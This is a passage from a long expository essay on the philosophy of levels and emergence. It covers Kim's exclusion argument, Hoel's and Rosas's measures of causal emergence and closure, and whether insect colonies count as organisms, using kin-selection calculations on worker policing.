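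Guarino thinks identity conditions result from how we conceptualise the world, which is a more serious problem for realists. If he is right, the argument may show only that "statue" and "clay" are concepts with different rules for counting. This seems right for many social things. When two banks merge, lawyers decide whether one of them continues or a new bank replaces both. It is less plausible for an animal, because whether a dog is still alive does not depend on our rules for the word "dog". The argument therefore supports realism about organisms more than realism about companies.

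### The case against levels

Angela Potochnik and the ecologist Brian McGill argue that nature is too varied to sort into levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites their example of blue whales and yeast cells, which are both organisms and so should be at the same level. But a whale's parts include organs and tissues, while a yeast cell's include a nucleus and a membrane, so no single level below "organism" contains the parts of both. The bacteria in the whale's gut add another difficulty because they are both organisms and parts of the whale.

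Markus Eronen, in *Levels of Organization*, proposes replacing levels with better-defined notions such as scale and composition. We can say how large a cell is, how quickly it divides and which organism it belongs to, and it is not obvious what we add by placing it at "the cellular level". We then don't have to decide where one level stops and the next begins.

One objection in the encyclopedia is that cells vary too much in size for any range on a scale to replace the cellular level. That is true, but Eronen could reply that in that case biologists are generalising about a kind of thing, the cell, and that we can recognise kinds without ranking them in layers.

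Some defenders of levels answer that the sceptics are attacking a version hardly anyone still holds, the uniform layers of Oppenheim and Putnam. Eronen himself, with Daniel Brooks, has defended levels as a heuristic, a rough guide that helps scientists decide which details to ignore but may fail in some cases. Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, thinks that this approach and the search for a more precise definition both have drawbacks, and that it's worse when different philosophers pursue both at once. Her complaint is reasonable, because readers then can't tell whether "level" stands for a precise claim or a rule of thumb.

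The philosopher John Heil has a different objection, which would apply even if nature were perfectly tidy. In passages that List quotes, Heil accepts that the special sciences use terms we cannot translate into physics, and that speaking of levels of description is sometimes useful. But he denies that levels of being follow from this, because that inference assumes we can "read off" the structure of the world from the structure of our language.

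An example from Dewar and colleagues supports him, although they use it for another purpose. In a version with coins, there is an endless series of tosses, and one language can describe the result of any particular toss. Its sentences can have any finite length. A second language has one basic sentence, "Every toss lands heads." The tosses settle whether this sentence is true, so it supervenes on them. But no sentence in the first language means the same thing, because each mentions only finitely many tosses. The second description is therefore irreducible to the first, even though the situation contains only coin tosses.

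List argues more generally that when a higher level supervenes on a lower one, its descriptions can rarely be translated into the lower level's language. If there are infinitely many lower-level worlds, there are uncountably many sets of them, but a language has only countably many sentences, so most sets of worlds have no sentence that describes them. This is correct, but it doesn't tell us how often translation fails in real sciences, because the sets that interest scientists are not a random sample of all sets. Dewar and colleagues prove that for ordinary logical languages, translation does follow from supervenience under two conditions. The two descriptions must agree wherever they share vocabulary, and a single theory in their combined language must pick out exactly the combinations of lower-level and higher-level facts that are possible.

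Some social theorists reject the idea that society has levels. *A flat social reality?*, a post on the blog Understanding Society, sets out their view before arguing against it. On this view, called a flat ontology, the social world consists of individual people, what they can do, and their relationships. A social movement, an organisation and a police force are all organised groups of people, and none of them is at a higher level than its members.

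The post objects that a fish is more than a collection of cells because it has a stable internal organisation, and that the same is true of firms and armies. It adds that we can study kinship systems and businesses directly, so we should not adopt an ontology that leaves them out. Neither point is decisive, because a flat ontology includes relationships and can therefore describe a firm's organisation, and someone who thinks a firm consists of related individuals can still study firms. The banknote behind the cabinet is a harder case. It changes the amount of money without changing anyone's abilities or relationships, so a flat ontology has to include records and objects as well as people. The post's main objection is that social structures have causal powers of their own. That objection depends on whether higher levels can cause anything at all.

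### Levels inside a mechanism

Craver and the philosopher William Bechtel keep a narrower notion of levels that avoids many of these objections. On their account, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of the mechanism that produces the other's behaviour. They give up the idea of layers that run through all of nature.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their standard example, an animal's memory for places. At the top level, the animal finds its way through a maze. The hippocampus, a brain region, helps it do this by forming a map of the surroundings. Connections between nerve cells in the hippocampus grow stronger with use, which helps to form the map. Receptor molecules on those cells help to strengthen the connections. We discover these four levels by investigating this particular mechanism, and a mechanism for folding proteins has quite different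 levels.

Blue whales and yeast are no problem for this account, because it does not place organisms at a common level. Even within one mechanism, a site on a receptor molecule and a protein in another part of the cell may belong to different sub-mechanisms, in which case neither is above, below or at the same level as the other.

The account also lacks most of what people wanted from layers. In a bank's mechanism for approving loans, the loan officer and the credit-scoring software are both working parts one level below the approval process, so the ranking doesn't separate minds from matter. Eronen objects that levels of this kind add little to the idea of a mechanism with parts. Some philosophers of mechanism now agree that the levels are not distinct layers of reality. Peter Fazekas describes them as groups of interacting parts in a single causal network, and Craver himself, with two colleagues,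 has defended a similar "flat" interpretation. The account is still useful, because a scientist who knows that a receptor is a working part of memory knows where to intervene.

### What follows from an indispensable description?

List thinks the success of higher-level sciences is evidence of higher levels in the world. He adapts an argument for scientific realism, according to which it would be a miracle if our best theories worked so well without being at least roughly true. He argues that it would similarly be surprising if science needed several levels of description and nothing in reality corresponded to them.

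He also points out that if every sentence of a language is true or false, we can define a set of possible worlds that settle all of its sentences and nothing more. This set is an ontological level in his sense. But we could do the same for the language of astrology, so this formal construction doesn't show that a level is real. The case for its reality depends on how successful the description is.

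Suppose the only way to predict withdrawals from a bank is to use a few totals, such as its uninsured deposits and its losses on bonds. Then these totals must track something that affects withdrawals, and most of the details they leave out must make little difference or cancel out. That is a fact about the bank, and it would be true even if no economist had noticed it. Similarly, in Simon's building, the average temperature of a room is useful for prediction because the walls between rooms are thick. An average over cubicles chosen at random from different rooms would be much less useful. Anyone who says that higher levels exist only in our descriptions has to explain why some descriptions predict better than others, and the explanation will mention features of the world such as walls.

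But we need a description partly because of our own limits. Broad's mathematical archangel, given enough physical information, might predict each withdrawal without using any totals. If it checked, it would still find that the totals predict withdrawals, so the regularity doesn't depend on our limits.

The usefulness of a higher-level description doesn't imply that the world contains an extra ingredient or law, since we can explain gliders in the Game of Life completely by the rules for cells. Nor does it imply that useful descriptions fall into a single order, or that each system has only one good description. A useful noun also need not name a further object. Engineers rely on centres of gravity, but a ring's centre of gravity is in the empty space in its middle.

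The same caution applies to an analyst who predicts a bank's behaviour by saying it wants to reduce its exposure to property. Whether the bank has that desire depends on what a desire is. If having a desire means behaving in a certain pattern, as Dennett believes, the analyst's success is good evidence that the bank has one. If a desire also requires something else, such as feelings or a certain kind of inner organisation, we would need separate evidence of that.

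## Can a higher layer cause anything?

An analyst who blames a bank run on the bank's losses treats a higher-level fact as a cause. But a run consists of people moving about and data changing in servers, and all of that may already have physical causes. Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into the exclusion argument, set out at length in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). The argument descends from the dilemma that Pepper posed to the British emergentists.

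### The exclusion argument

Kim was mainly concerned with minds. Suppose that a loan officer's decision to approve a mortgage makes her finger press a key. His argument needs five premises:

- *Dependence.* The decision supervenes on a physical state, roughly the state of her brain, which is enough to guarantee it.
- *Distinctness.* The decision is not identical to that brain state, since other brain states could have realised the same decision.
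- *Closure.* If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
- *Exclusion.* An event does not have two separate sufficient causes at the same time unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit a man's heart together and either would have killed him.
- *No general overdetermination.* Decisions and brain states are not like the two bullets.

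The finger's movement is a physical event, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause. The decision is distinct from that cause, so by exclusion it did not cause the movement. The officer's relief at finishing is a mental event, but it also has a physical base, and Kim argued that the only way to bring about the relief is to bring about that base. By the same reasoning, the decision cannot bring about the base, so it causes neither physical nor mental events.

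Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject a premise. Lloyd Morgan would have rejected closure, because he thought physical events in a living body would go differently without the life in it. Reductionists reject distinctness. They hold that the decision is the brain state, so there is only one cause. Kim himself took this view of beliefs and intentions, but not of the felt quality of experiences.

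None of the premises depends on anything special about minds. A bank's insolvency also supervenes on physical facts, and many different physical states could realise it, so the same argument implies that insolvency never caused a run. It applies equally to cell division and changes in the law. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) says that, on this argument, causal powers "drain away" to the bottom level of any system. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that if there is no bottom level, they would drain away completely.

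Kim denied that his argument went this far. He held that two properties compete as causes only when they belong to the same thing, as an officer's decision and the state of her brain do. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its parts can do, and no part weighs ten kilograms, so the table's weight doesn't compete with the properties of its parts.

All of a table's particles together, in their actual arrangement, can do what the table does, even though no single particle can, and the closure premise applies to them together. The table's weight escapes the argument only because it is just the sum of its parts' weights, and so reduces to them. If Fodor was right about money, a bank's insolvency is much harder to identify with a physical quantity. So the argument applies to societies and institutions at least as much as to minds.

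### Causes that make a difference

The most popular reply is that the exclusion argument confuses being sufficient for an effect with being its cause. In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks when shown a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo held that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include everything the effect needed and nothing else. The proportional cause here is that the triangle was red.

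James Woodward reached a similar view from the way scientists run experiments. On his account, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change that can affect the second variable only through the first.

In 2009, Christian List and Peter Menzies used the idea to answer Kim directly. In their account, a state C makes the difference to an effect E when E would occur if C did and would not occur if C did not. We can apply this test to Hoel's example of a thermostat that reads 20°C.

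| Candidate cause | If it occurs, is the reading 20? | If it does not occur, is the reading something else? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state of every molecule in the room | Yes | No: another arrangement with the same temperature gives the same reading |
| The room's temperature of 20°C | Yes | Yes |

The temperature, rather than the exact state of the molecules, makes the difference to the effect. The higher-level state therefore excludes the lower-level one as a cause, which is the reverse of what Kim expected. List and Menzies showed that this happens whenever a higher-level state makes the difference and the effect would have survived small changes in how that state was realised.

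The reply fails if the effect depends on the details. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but one kind of cholesterol raises the risk and another does not. Raising a patient's total cholesterol by a tenth therefore has no definite effect until someone specifies which kind to raise. Similarly, the number of customers who withdraw from a bank doesn't determine the effect if a few of them own most of the deposits, as in the runs of March 2023. Higher-level descriptions also can't explain very detailed effects. In another of Hoel's examples, a signal reliably makes a neuron fire but doesn't determine exactly which ions cross its membrane.

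Proportionality can also favour strange causes. If the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles it, "seeing red or being tickled" fits the pecking better than "seeing red" does. We need some other reason to prefer the natural description.

Kim answered that causes have to produce their effects. When a gardener goes on holiday and her plants die, her absence makes a difference to them, but nothing passes from her to them. If causing means producing, the test in the table doesn't show that temperature causes anything, because it is the molecules that move the thermostat's parts.

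This answer protects the exclusion argument but limits what it can show. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that the equations of advanced physics relate the states of a system at different times without singling out one as the producer of another. If he was right, production may be missing from the lowest layer too. But a regulator deciding whether to raise a bank's capital or reassure its customers needs to know about difference-making, and higher layers clearly contain causes in that sense.

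### Measuring causation in bits

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues wanted a number that shows at which level a system's causes are strongest. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a quantity called *effective information*. To calculate it, we imagine putting a system into each of its possible states equally often and recording where it goes next. Effective information is the amount that the starting state tells us, on average, about the next one. If H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, then

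effective information = H(next state) − H(next state, given the starting state)

Hoel's main example has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7. If it is in state 8, it stays there.

If we start the system in each of its eight states equally often, it also ends up in each equally often, so our uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For seven of the starting states, knowing the state still leaves seven equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807 bits of uncertainty. For the eighth, the next state is certain. The average uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.807 ≈ 2.456 bits, so the effective information is 3 − 2.456 ≈ 0.544 bits.

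Now group states 1 to 7 together as A and call state 8 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we start in A half the time and B half the time, our uncertainty about the next group is 1 bit. Knowing the starting group removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of gain *causal emergence*.

Hoel compares grouping to an error-correcting code. Someone who sends messages over a noisy line can use several signals for the same letter. She sends fewer letters this way, but they all arrive because confusing those signals with one another does no harm. Causal emergence does not require randomness, however. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six logic gates whose effective information rises from 2.43 bits to 3 when he groups the gates, because many of the detailed states lead to the same next state.

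### Is the gain real?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the gain comes from changing the weights halfway through. If each of the eight states is equally likely, then group A has a probability of 7/8, not 1/2. With those weights, our uncertainty about the next group is

7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.544 bits

Knowing the starting group removes all the uncertainty, so the groups carry exactly as much information as the eight states did. Aaronson adds that this could hardly have turned out otherwise. The detailed state determines the group, so with matching weights the detailed description always predicts at least as well as the grouped one.

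Hoel replies that we don't weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms in each. To find out whether the switch controls a lamp, we compare "up" with "down" on equal terms, much as a medical trial compares a drug with a placebo. This is a good reason to use equal weights when testing the switch, but it doesn't justify comparing 1 bit with 0.544. A researcher who works with the eight states can also start the system in state 8 half the time and in each of the others one time in fourteen. The starting state then provides 1 bit of information about the next one, the same as the groups do. Hoel's own comparison with communication supports this, since he accepts that no grouping can carry more information than the best mix of detailed starting states.

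*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's theory, objects that his higher-level interventions are ambiguous. Hoel defines "set the system to A" as an average over all the ways of doing so, which is harmless in the example because every state in A leads back to A. With total cholesterol, an average would hide the fact that the two ways of raising it have different effects. The critique also shows that leaving out a variable and then grouping the states may give a different model from doing the same steps in the reverse order.

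Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that effective information shows which description explains and predicts best, not where the causal powers are. Putting the system into group A means putting it into one of states 1 to 7, so each higher-level intervention is also a lower-level one. Regrouping the states doesn't change the system. Dewhurst thinks Hoel has found a way to identify real patterns in Dennett's sense, which would be useful even though it gives the higher level no new causal powers. If Dewhurst is right, the measure supports the difference-making reply to Kim but doesn't provide a separate one.

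### The 2025 revision

Hoel has since replaced effective information with two simpler ideas. A cause is *sufficient* to the extent that it makes its effect certain, and *necessary* to the extent that the effect would not occur without it. For a whole system with n states, he generalises these to

- determinism = 1 − H(next state, given the starting state) / log₂ n
- specificity = H(next state) / log₂ n

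and scores a description by adding them and subtracting 1. The eight states have a determinism of 0.18 and a specificity of 1, so they score 0.18. The two groups score 1. In the old theory, the level with the most effective information was the only one that counted. Now each level contributes whatever it adds, so the eight states keep their 0.18 and the grouping adds 0.82.

Hoel still recommends equal weights, but says the new theory can find emergence without them. The example supports this. If A has a weight of 7/8 and B a weight of 1/8, the groups score 0.54, still well above 0.18. But this does not fully answer Aaronson. The new score is the information in bits divided by the most that n states could carry. Both descriptions carry 0.544 bits, and the groups score higher only because we divide by 1 instead of 3.

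The comparison also changes both the cause and the effect. State 3 gives us only a one-in-seven chance of guessing the next state, but it guarantees that the next group will be A. The detailed state is therefore sufficient for the higher-level effect but not necessary, because state 4 would have had the same effect. This is Yablo's point about scarlet and red, and the scores make it more precise but don't strengthen it.

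The gain disappears if each detailed state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. Classical mechanics describes an isolated system in this way. Hoel answers that only a model of the whole universe would be free of outside disturbances, and that scientists hardly ever work with such models. That is a fair description of science, but the amount of causal emergence may then depend on what we leave out of the model.

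*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) applies the revised score to every possible grouping of the states in small systems. One system has six states and so, like the die, 203 possible groupings. It scores 0.63 before any grouping. One way of sorting the states into three groups lowers this to 0.13, while sorting them into the right pairs raises it to 0.84. In another system, with five states, only five of the 52 groupings improve on everything below them. The grouping that contributes most separates the system's starting states, the states it cycles between and its end states, as one would hope. So the score is a reasonable test for useful groupings, even if it does not measure an extra causal power.

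### Levels that predict themselves

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for levels that are self-contained rather than stronger than the ones below. They use software as their model: when a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on what individual electrons are doing.

A higher level is *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete lower-level past does. In symbols, if X is the detailed process, Z is the higher-level one and I is the information that one thing carries about another, then

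I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Their small example is a gas in a box with two connected chambers. At each step, we pick one molecule at random and move it to the other chamber. Suppose three of four molecules are on the left. There is a 3/4 chance that we pick one of those three, which leaves two on the left, and a 1/4 chance that we pick the other, which leaves four. These chances are the same whichever three molecules are on the left. The number on the left is therefore informationally closed, and we can simulate it exactly without tracking individual molecules.

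The closure breaks if just one molecule, D, is sticky and moves only half the time when we pick it. If A, B and C are on the left, the number there still falls with probability 3/4. If A, B and D are on the left, the probability is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. Knowing which molecules are where now improves our prediction, so the count is no longer a self-contained level.

Hoel's eight-state system passes this test because, with matching weights, the starting group and the exact starting state both carry 0.544 bits about the next group. Informational closure requires this equality, which also undermined the claim of a causal gain.

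Rosas and colleagues also define *causal closure*. A higher level is causally closed if every lower-level distinction that matters for its future is visible at the higher level. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure. But it supports claims about interventions only if the model includes everything relevant. Otherwise, it is only about prediction.

*Computational closure* is a weaker property. It concerns the simplest machine that reproduces a process, which has one internal state for each set of pasts that lead to the same forecast. A higher level is computationally closed if merging states of the lower level's machine produces the higher level's machine. If the higher-level state depends only on the present lower-level state, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

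Some of their examples come from models of minds and societies. In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, each neuron's chance of firing depends only on how closely the whole network's current activity resembles each stored memory. Those resemblances form a closed level. In some simulations of refugees moving between camps, the number of people in each camp also forms a closed level, so it doesn't matter who is where. But this holds only under certain conditions, and real people are often more like the sticky molecule.

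A process can be informationally closed without doing anything interesting. A series of coin tosses is closed because nothing predicts it, and two copies of the same process count as two closed levels. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing the machines. The coin's machine has a single state, so it performs no real computation, and the two copies have the same machine, so they count as one. Hoel objects that closure picks out accurate summaries without showing that they add any causation. He is right, but given the problems with his own measure, claiming less may be an advantage.

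The two approaches can also be combined. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that Hoel's original method chose the grouping with the most effective information, regardless of how far that grouping departed from closure. Later versions also require the higher-level states to predict the lower-level ones to a set accuracy.

### From toy systems to real data

Scientists have calculated causal emergence for brain scans and gene networks, according to Hoel. These results are harder to interpret than the examples above, where we know every transition probability. A brain scan records what a brain did, so anyone calculating effective information from it has to infer what would have happened under interventions that nobody made.

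These measures are also hard to apply to large systems. Jansma and Hoel describe their work as a proof of principle, and their largest systems have 40 states, fewer than the 64 that six on-off neurons can have. Their method for larger systems samples the possible groupings instead of checking them all. Rosas and colleagues say their theory is not easy to apply to large datasets because the machines they must estimate can become very big. These measures are therefore not yet good evidence that any particular brain, bank or society has a self-contained higher level. They are more useful for working out what such evidence would look like.

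### Downward causation

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term "downward causation" in 1974 for the influence of a higher level on a lower one. One of his examples was the jaw of a termite. Natural selection favours jaws that work, so we need facts about whole animals to explain why certain proteins are where they are. In a simpler case from McKenzie, slowly pushing a piston into an insulated cylinder of gas increases the average kinetic energy of the molecules.

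Neither case conflicts with physics. The molecules speed up because they bounce off an advancing wall, and each bounce obeys the usual laws. These cases also differ from claims that a whole acts on its own parts at a single moment. A wheel rolling downhill carries its molecules along, but its rolling consists partly of their motion, so it can't also be a separate cause of that motion.

If Kim is right, a higher-level state can cause something in only two ways. It may be identical to a physical state, in which case its influence is ordinary physical causation. Otherwise it must bring about something that physical causes do not, and closure is false. The second case would be strong emergence, as in the configurational forces for which McLaughlin found no evidence.

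On the difference-making view, downward causation is common and requires no new forces. When a regulator revokes a bank's licence, the tellers stop taking deposits, and many banknotes stay in customers' pockets. If the regulator had not revoked the licence, those notes would have moved. But the licence makes no difference to the exact position of each fibre in the paper, so it influences only lower-level facts that are coarse enough.

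Effective information can measure such an influence. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) considers the effective information from a higher-level variable to the complete lower-level state at the next step. In Hoel's system, choosing between A and B with equal probability gives 1 bit, because the choice determines whether the next state is 8 or one of the other seven, but not which of the seven.

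A level can be closed without exerting downward causation. In the gas, the number of molecules on the left is a closed level, but it doesn't affect molecule A, which has the same chance of moving whatever the others do. In the Hopfield network, the state of the whole network does affect what each neuron does next.

*Reconciling emergences*, an earlier paper that Fernando Rosas also led, gives a mathematical definition of downward causation. Roughly, a feature of the whole must predict what a part will do in a way that no single part does. Suppose two switches start in random positions, and the first will be on at the next step if exactly one of them is on now, and off otherwise. Neither switch alone tells us anything about what the first will do, but whether exactly one is on determines it. The paper also describes *causal decoupling*, in which a feature of the whole predicts its own future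 but not the future of any single part. This would happen if both switches changed at random but always preserved whether exactly one was on.

In both cases, someone who knows the positions of both switches and the rule they follow can predict everything the feature of the whole predicts. The same is true of the gas, the Hopfield network and the eight-state system. All of these calculations derive the higher level from a complete set of lower-level probabilities, so they cannot detect strong emergence even if it exists. To show that the loan officer's anxiety has powers of its own, a scientist would have to find neurons in her brain behaving differently from what physical laws and the state of everything around them imply.

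## When is a group of organisms itself an organism?

A group can have effects of its own without being alive, so the claim that a colony or a society is an organism needs a separate argument. In *The Social Organism* (1860), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer listed four traits that societies share only with living bodies. Both start small and grow, become more complex as they grow, have parts that come to depend on one another, and outlive those parts.

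Spencer thought mutual dependence mattered most. When a mammal's lungs stop, its heart soon stops too. In *The Principles of Sociology* he compared this with ironworkers, who have to stop when the miners send them no materials. He also answered the objection that citizens live apart while cells are in contact. He said that cells coordinate through signals that pass along the body, and people coordinate through language, which works at a distance.

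Spencer took one difference between animals and societies most seriously: feeling is concentrated in the nervous system of a higher animal, whereas every member of a society can feel and the whole has "no corporate consciousness". He concluded that the state exists only for the benefit of its citizens, and that nobody should sacrifice the citizens' welfare to the supposed good of the state. He weakened the point by adding that labourers feel less than educated people do.

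This concession matters for politics, but it doesn't settle whether a society is an organism, since an oak is an organism and has no seat of feeling either. Spencer's larger problem is that parts can depend on one another and still be in conflict. Miners and ironworkers need each other, but they want different prices for ore and either group may strike, whereas the heart and lungs have no comparable conflict of interest.

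### Wheeler's ant colony

In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler gave better evidence for a similar claim. An ant colony meets his definition of an organism as a coordinated system of activities that obtains food, produces offspring of the same kind and protects itself.

His best parallel is reproduction. An animal has a germ line, the cells that can give rise to offspring, and a soma, the rest of the body, which dies with it. In an ant colony, the queen and the young winged males and females correspond to the germ line, and the normally sterile workers and soldiers to the soma. A mated queen is like a fertilised egg. She founds a colony and produces workers first. Only a mature colony produces new males and queens. A colony may last thirty or forty years, although its workers live three or four at most.

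Colonies also repair themselves. If a young colony loses all its workers, a queen with enough stored fat will raise new ones. If a colony loses its queen, a worker often develops ovaries and begins to lay, although she cannot produce workers or queens. Colonies even have their own parasites. Queens of some species invade another species' nest, and once the resident queen is dead, the workers raise the invader's young. Wheeler compared this to a barnacle that castrates a male crab, whose abdomen then widens to shelter the parasite as if it were a mass of eggs.

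Wheeler found Driesch's entelechy as useless for explaining colonies as others had found it for explaining animals. He hoped instead that biologists could study colonies to learn how parts come to cooperate, because ants are easier to observe and move around than cells.

He also counted human society as a true organism, which suggests that his definition was too broad. His evidence about repair is also ambiguous, because a worker that lays eggs after the queen disappears may be replacing a lost organ of the colony or taking a chance to have sons of her own. To tell which, we need to know what workers do while the queen is alive.

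### Cooperation and conflict

*Beyond Society* (Queller and Strassmann, 2009) proposes that an organism is a group of simpler units that cooperate almost unanimously and have hardly any conflict. It puts cooperation and conflict on separate axes, because units that don't cooperate aren't necessarily in conflict. A group can be high or low on each axis, which gives four kinds of group.

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
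|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Organism | Society |
| **Little cooperation** | Simple group | Competitors |

A Rice University press release, *What is the meaning of 'one'* (2009), gives some of their examples. A honeybee colony is an organism, and so is the Portuguese man-of-war, a floating colony of polyps that each do a specialised job. A city needs a lot of cooperation but is "far too full of conflicts" to qualify.

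Queller and Strassmann conclude that the parts of an organism need not touch, be closely related or belong to the same species. Spencer was therefore right that a scattered group can be an organism, but by this test he was wrong about societies.

The test has no sharp threshold, and a group's place on the chart can change. *Contextual organismality* criticizes such schemes for treating groups as fairly static, and cites a warning by the biologists Francis Ratnieks and Kern Reeve against using "superorganism" as an all-or-nothing category. For example, if a honeybee colony loses its queen and cannot raise another, many of its workers start to lay eggs, and conflict rises in a group that had almost none.

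### When selection works only on groups

Biologists often describe an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, because natural selection tends to produce traits that have this effect. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the Superorganism*, asked when we can say the same of a group. Their answer draws on an equation by George Price, which divides the effect of selection into two parts. For groups of equal size whose members have offspring like themselves,

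w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

An individual's value for some trait is z, its number of offspring is w, and Z and W are its group's averages of z and w. The left side is the change in the population's average trait, multiplied by average fitness. The first term on the right measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within groups, averaged over all groups.

Suppose two groups of ten animals. The first has eight helpers and two idlers, and the second has two helpers and eight idlers. Helpers increase the number of offspring everyone in their group has, but helping reduces the helper's own number. In the first group each helper has 16 offspring and each idler 18, and in the second each helper has 10 and each idler 12.

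Helpers fall from 80% to 78% of the first group and from 20% to 17% of the second. But the first group has 164 offspring and the second only 116, so helpers rise from 50% to 53% of the whole population. In Price's equation, selection between groups contributes 0.72 and selection within them −0.32.

Selection between groups is stronger here, but we still can't treat either group as if natural selection had designed it to succeed, because selection within the group opposes helping. Gardner and Grafen therefore require the second term to be zero. This happens if the members are clones, because z is then the same for all of them, or if something completely represses competition between them, so that w is the same for all of them. This condition is much stricter than requiring only that selection between groups occurs.

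The cells of a human body come close to meeting this condition, since they all descend from one fertilised egg. Ants and bees in a colony are usually not clones, so their colonies must rely on repressing competition. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* reports that Gardner and Grafen count such groups as adaptive units only to a lesser extent than clonal groups.

The original theory also left out class differences, such as that between queens and workers, although biologists mostly use "superorganism" for colonies that have them. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) has since provided a version for insects that can live only in such colonies.

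### Why a worker might destroy her sister's eggs

In bees, wasps and ants, fertilised eggs normally become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. Strassmann and Queller (2007) note in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* that workers do try to produce sons and that other workers often prevent them. Kin selection explains both behaviours. A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives who have copies of it, so the chance that each relative has a copy matters.

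If a queen has mated equally with n males, a gene picked at random from one of her workers is as likely to have come from the queen as from the worker's father.

- *A brother* has no father. He can have a copy only if the gene came from the queen, and then with probability 1/2. His relatedness to the worker is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- *A sister* also has a 1/2 chance of sharing a gene that came from the queen. If the gene came from the father, she has it whenever she has the same father, because a male has only one set of genes and passes on all of it. This has a probability of 1/n, so her relatedness is 1/4 + 1/(2n).
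- *A nephew*, the son of a sister, receives half of her genes. His relatedness is half of hers, or 1/8 + 1/(4n).

A worker gains by replacing a nephew with a brother if 1/4 is greater than 1/8 + 1/(4n), which is true when n is greater than 2.

| Queen's mates | Own son | Brother | Average nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

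If the queen has ten mates, each worker does best by laying her own eggs and destroying those of other workers. Biologists call this destruction of eggs worker policing. It benefits the workers that do it, even if it also makes the colony more harmonious, so Gardner and Grafen deny that it is an adaptation of the group.

The calculation assumes that destroying an egg takes no time or energy and that exactly one brother takes the nephew's place. If workers that lay eggs do less work, selection could favor policing even when the queen has mated only once, provided that each nephew lost makes room for more than one and a half brothers.

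### Evidence from bees and wasps

Honeybee queens usually mate with a dozen or more males, so their workers are expected to police one another's egg-laying. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher placed male eggs from queens and from workers in honeybee colonies. After a day, about 61% of the queens' eggs remained, but only about 2% of the workers' eggs did. In colonies with a queen, workers lay roughly 7% of the male eggs, yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

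Comparisons between species are less clear. In 2004 Robert Hammond and Laurent Keller found that, across 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, relatedness did not explain whether queens or workers produced the males. Two years later, Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks analysed 90 species and found that relatedness did explain it. Policing was more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to one another's. The larger sample is better evidence, but relatedness can't be the only cause, because European hornet workers police even though their queens usually mate once.

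Wenseleers and Ratnieks also compared nine wasp species and the honeybee to see whether policing deters workers from laying eggs. In species that destroyed a larger share of workers' eggs, a smaller share of workers tried to lay. In colonies without a queen, where there is little policing, more workers stayed sterile in species whose workers were more closely related. Ten species is a small sample, but the results suggest that much of the workers' restraint in a normal colony comes from policing.

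A honeybee colony with a queen therefore passes Queller and Strassmann's test, which allows potential conflicts if few become actual. It also nearly meets Gardner and Grafen's condition, since almost no worker gains from competing. Wheeler's repair explanation looks incomplete, because some workers try to have sons even when no part of the colony is missing.

### Major transitions

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry describe insect colonies as one of several cases in the history of life where units that could once reproduce independently became able to do so only as parts of a larger unit. Genes joined to form chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and solitary insects gave rise to colonies.

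David Queller calls a transition "fraternal" if it unites relatives, such as the cells of an animal, and "egalitarian" if it unites unrelated partners, such as the two microbes. Both kinds need something to align the parts' interests. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* gives three examples: policing, a division of labour in reproduction, and a bottleneck, such as the single cell from which an animal grows.

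According to *Multicellularity in animals*, insect colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where each queen mated with a single male for life. With one mate (n = 1 in the formulas above), a worker's relatedness is 3/4 to a sister and 1/4 to a brother, which averages to 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Even a slight advantage in raising siblings is then enough to favour helping. The honeybee queen's many matings must have evolved later, and policing limits the conflict they create.

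On this account, a group is an individual only if its members cooperate and it produces offspring groups that resemble it, as a honeybee colony does when it swarms.

### Are human groups superorganisms?

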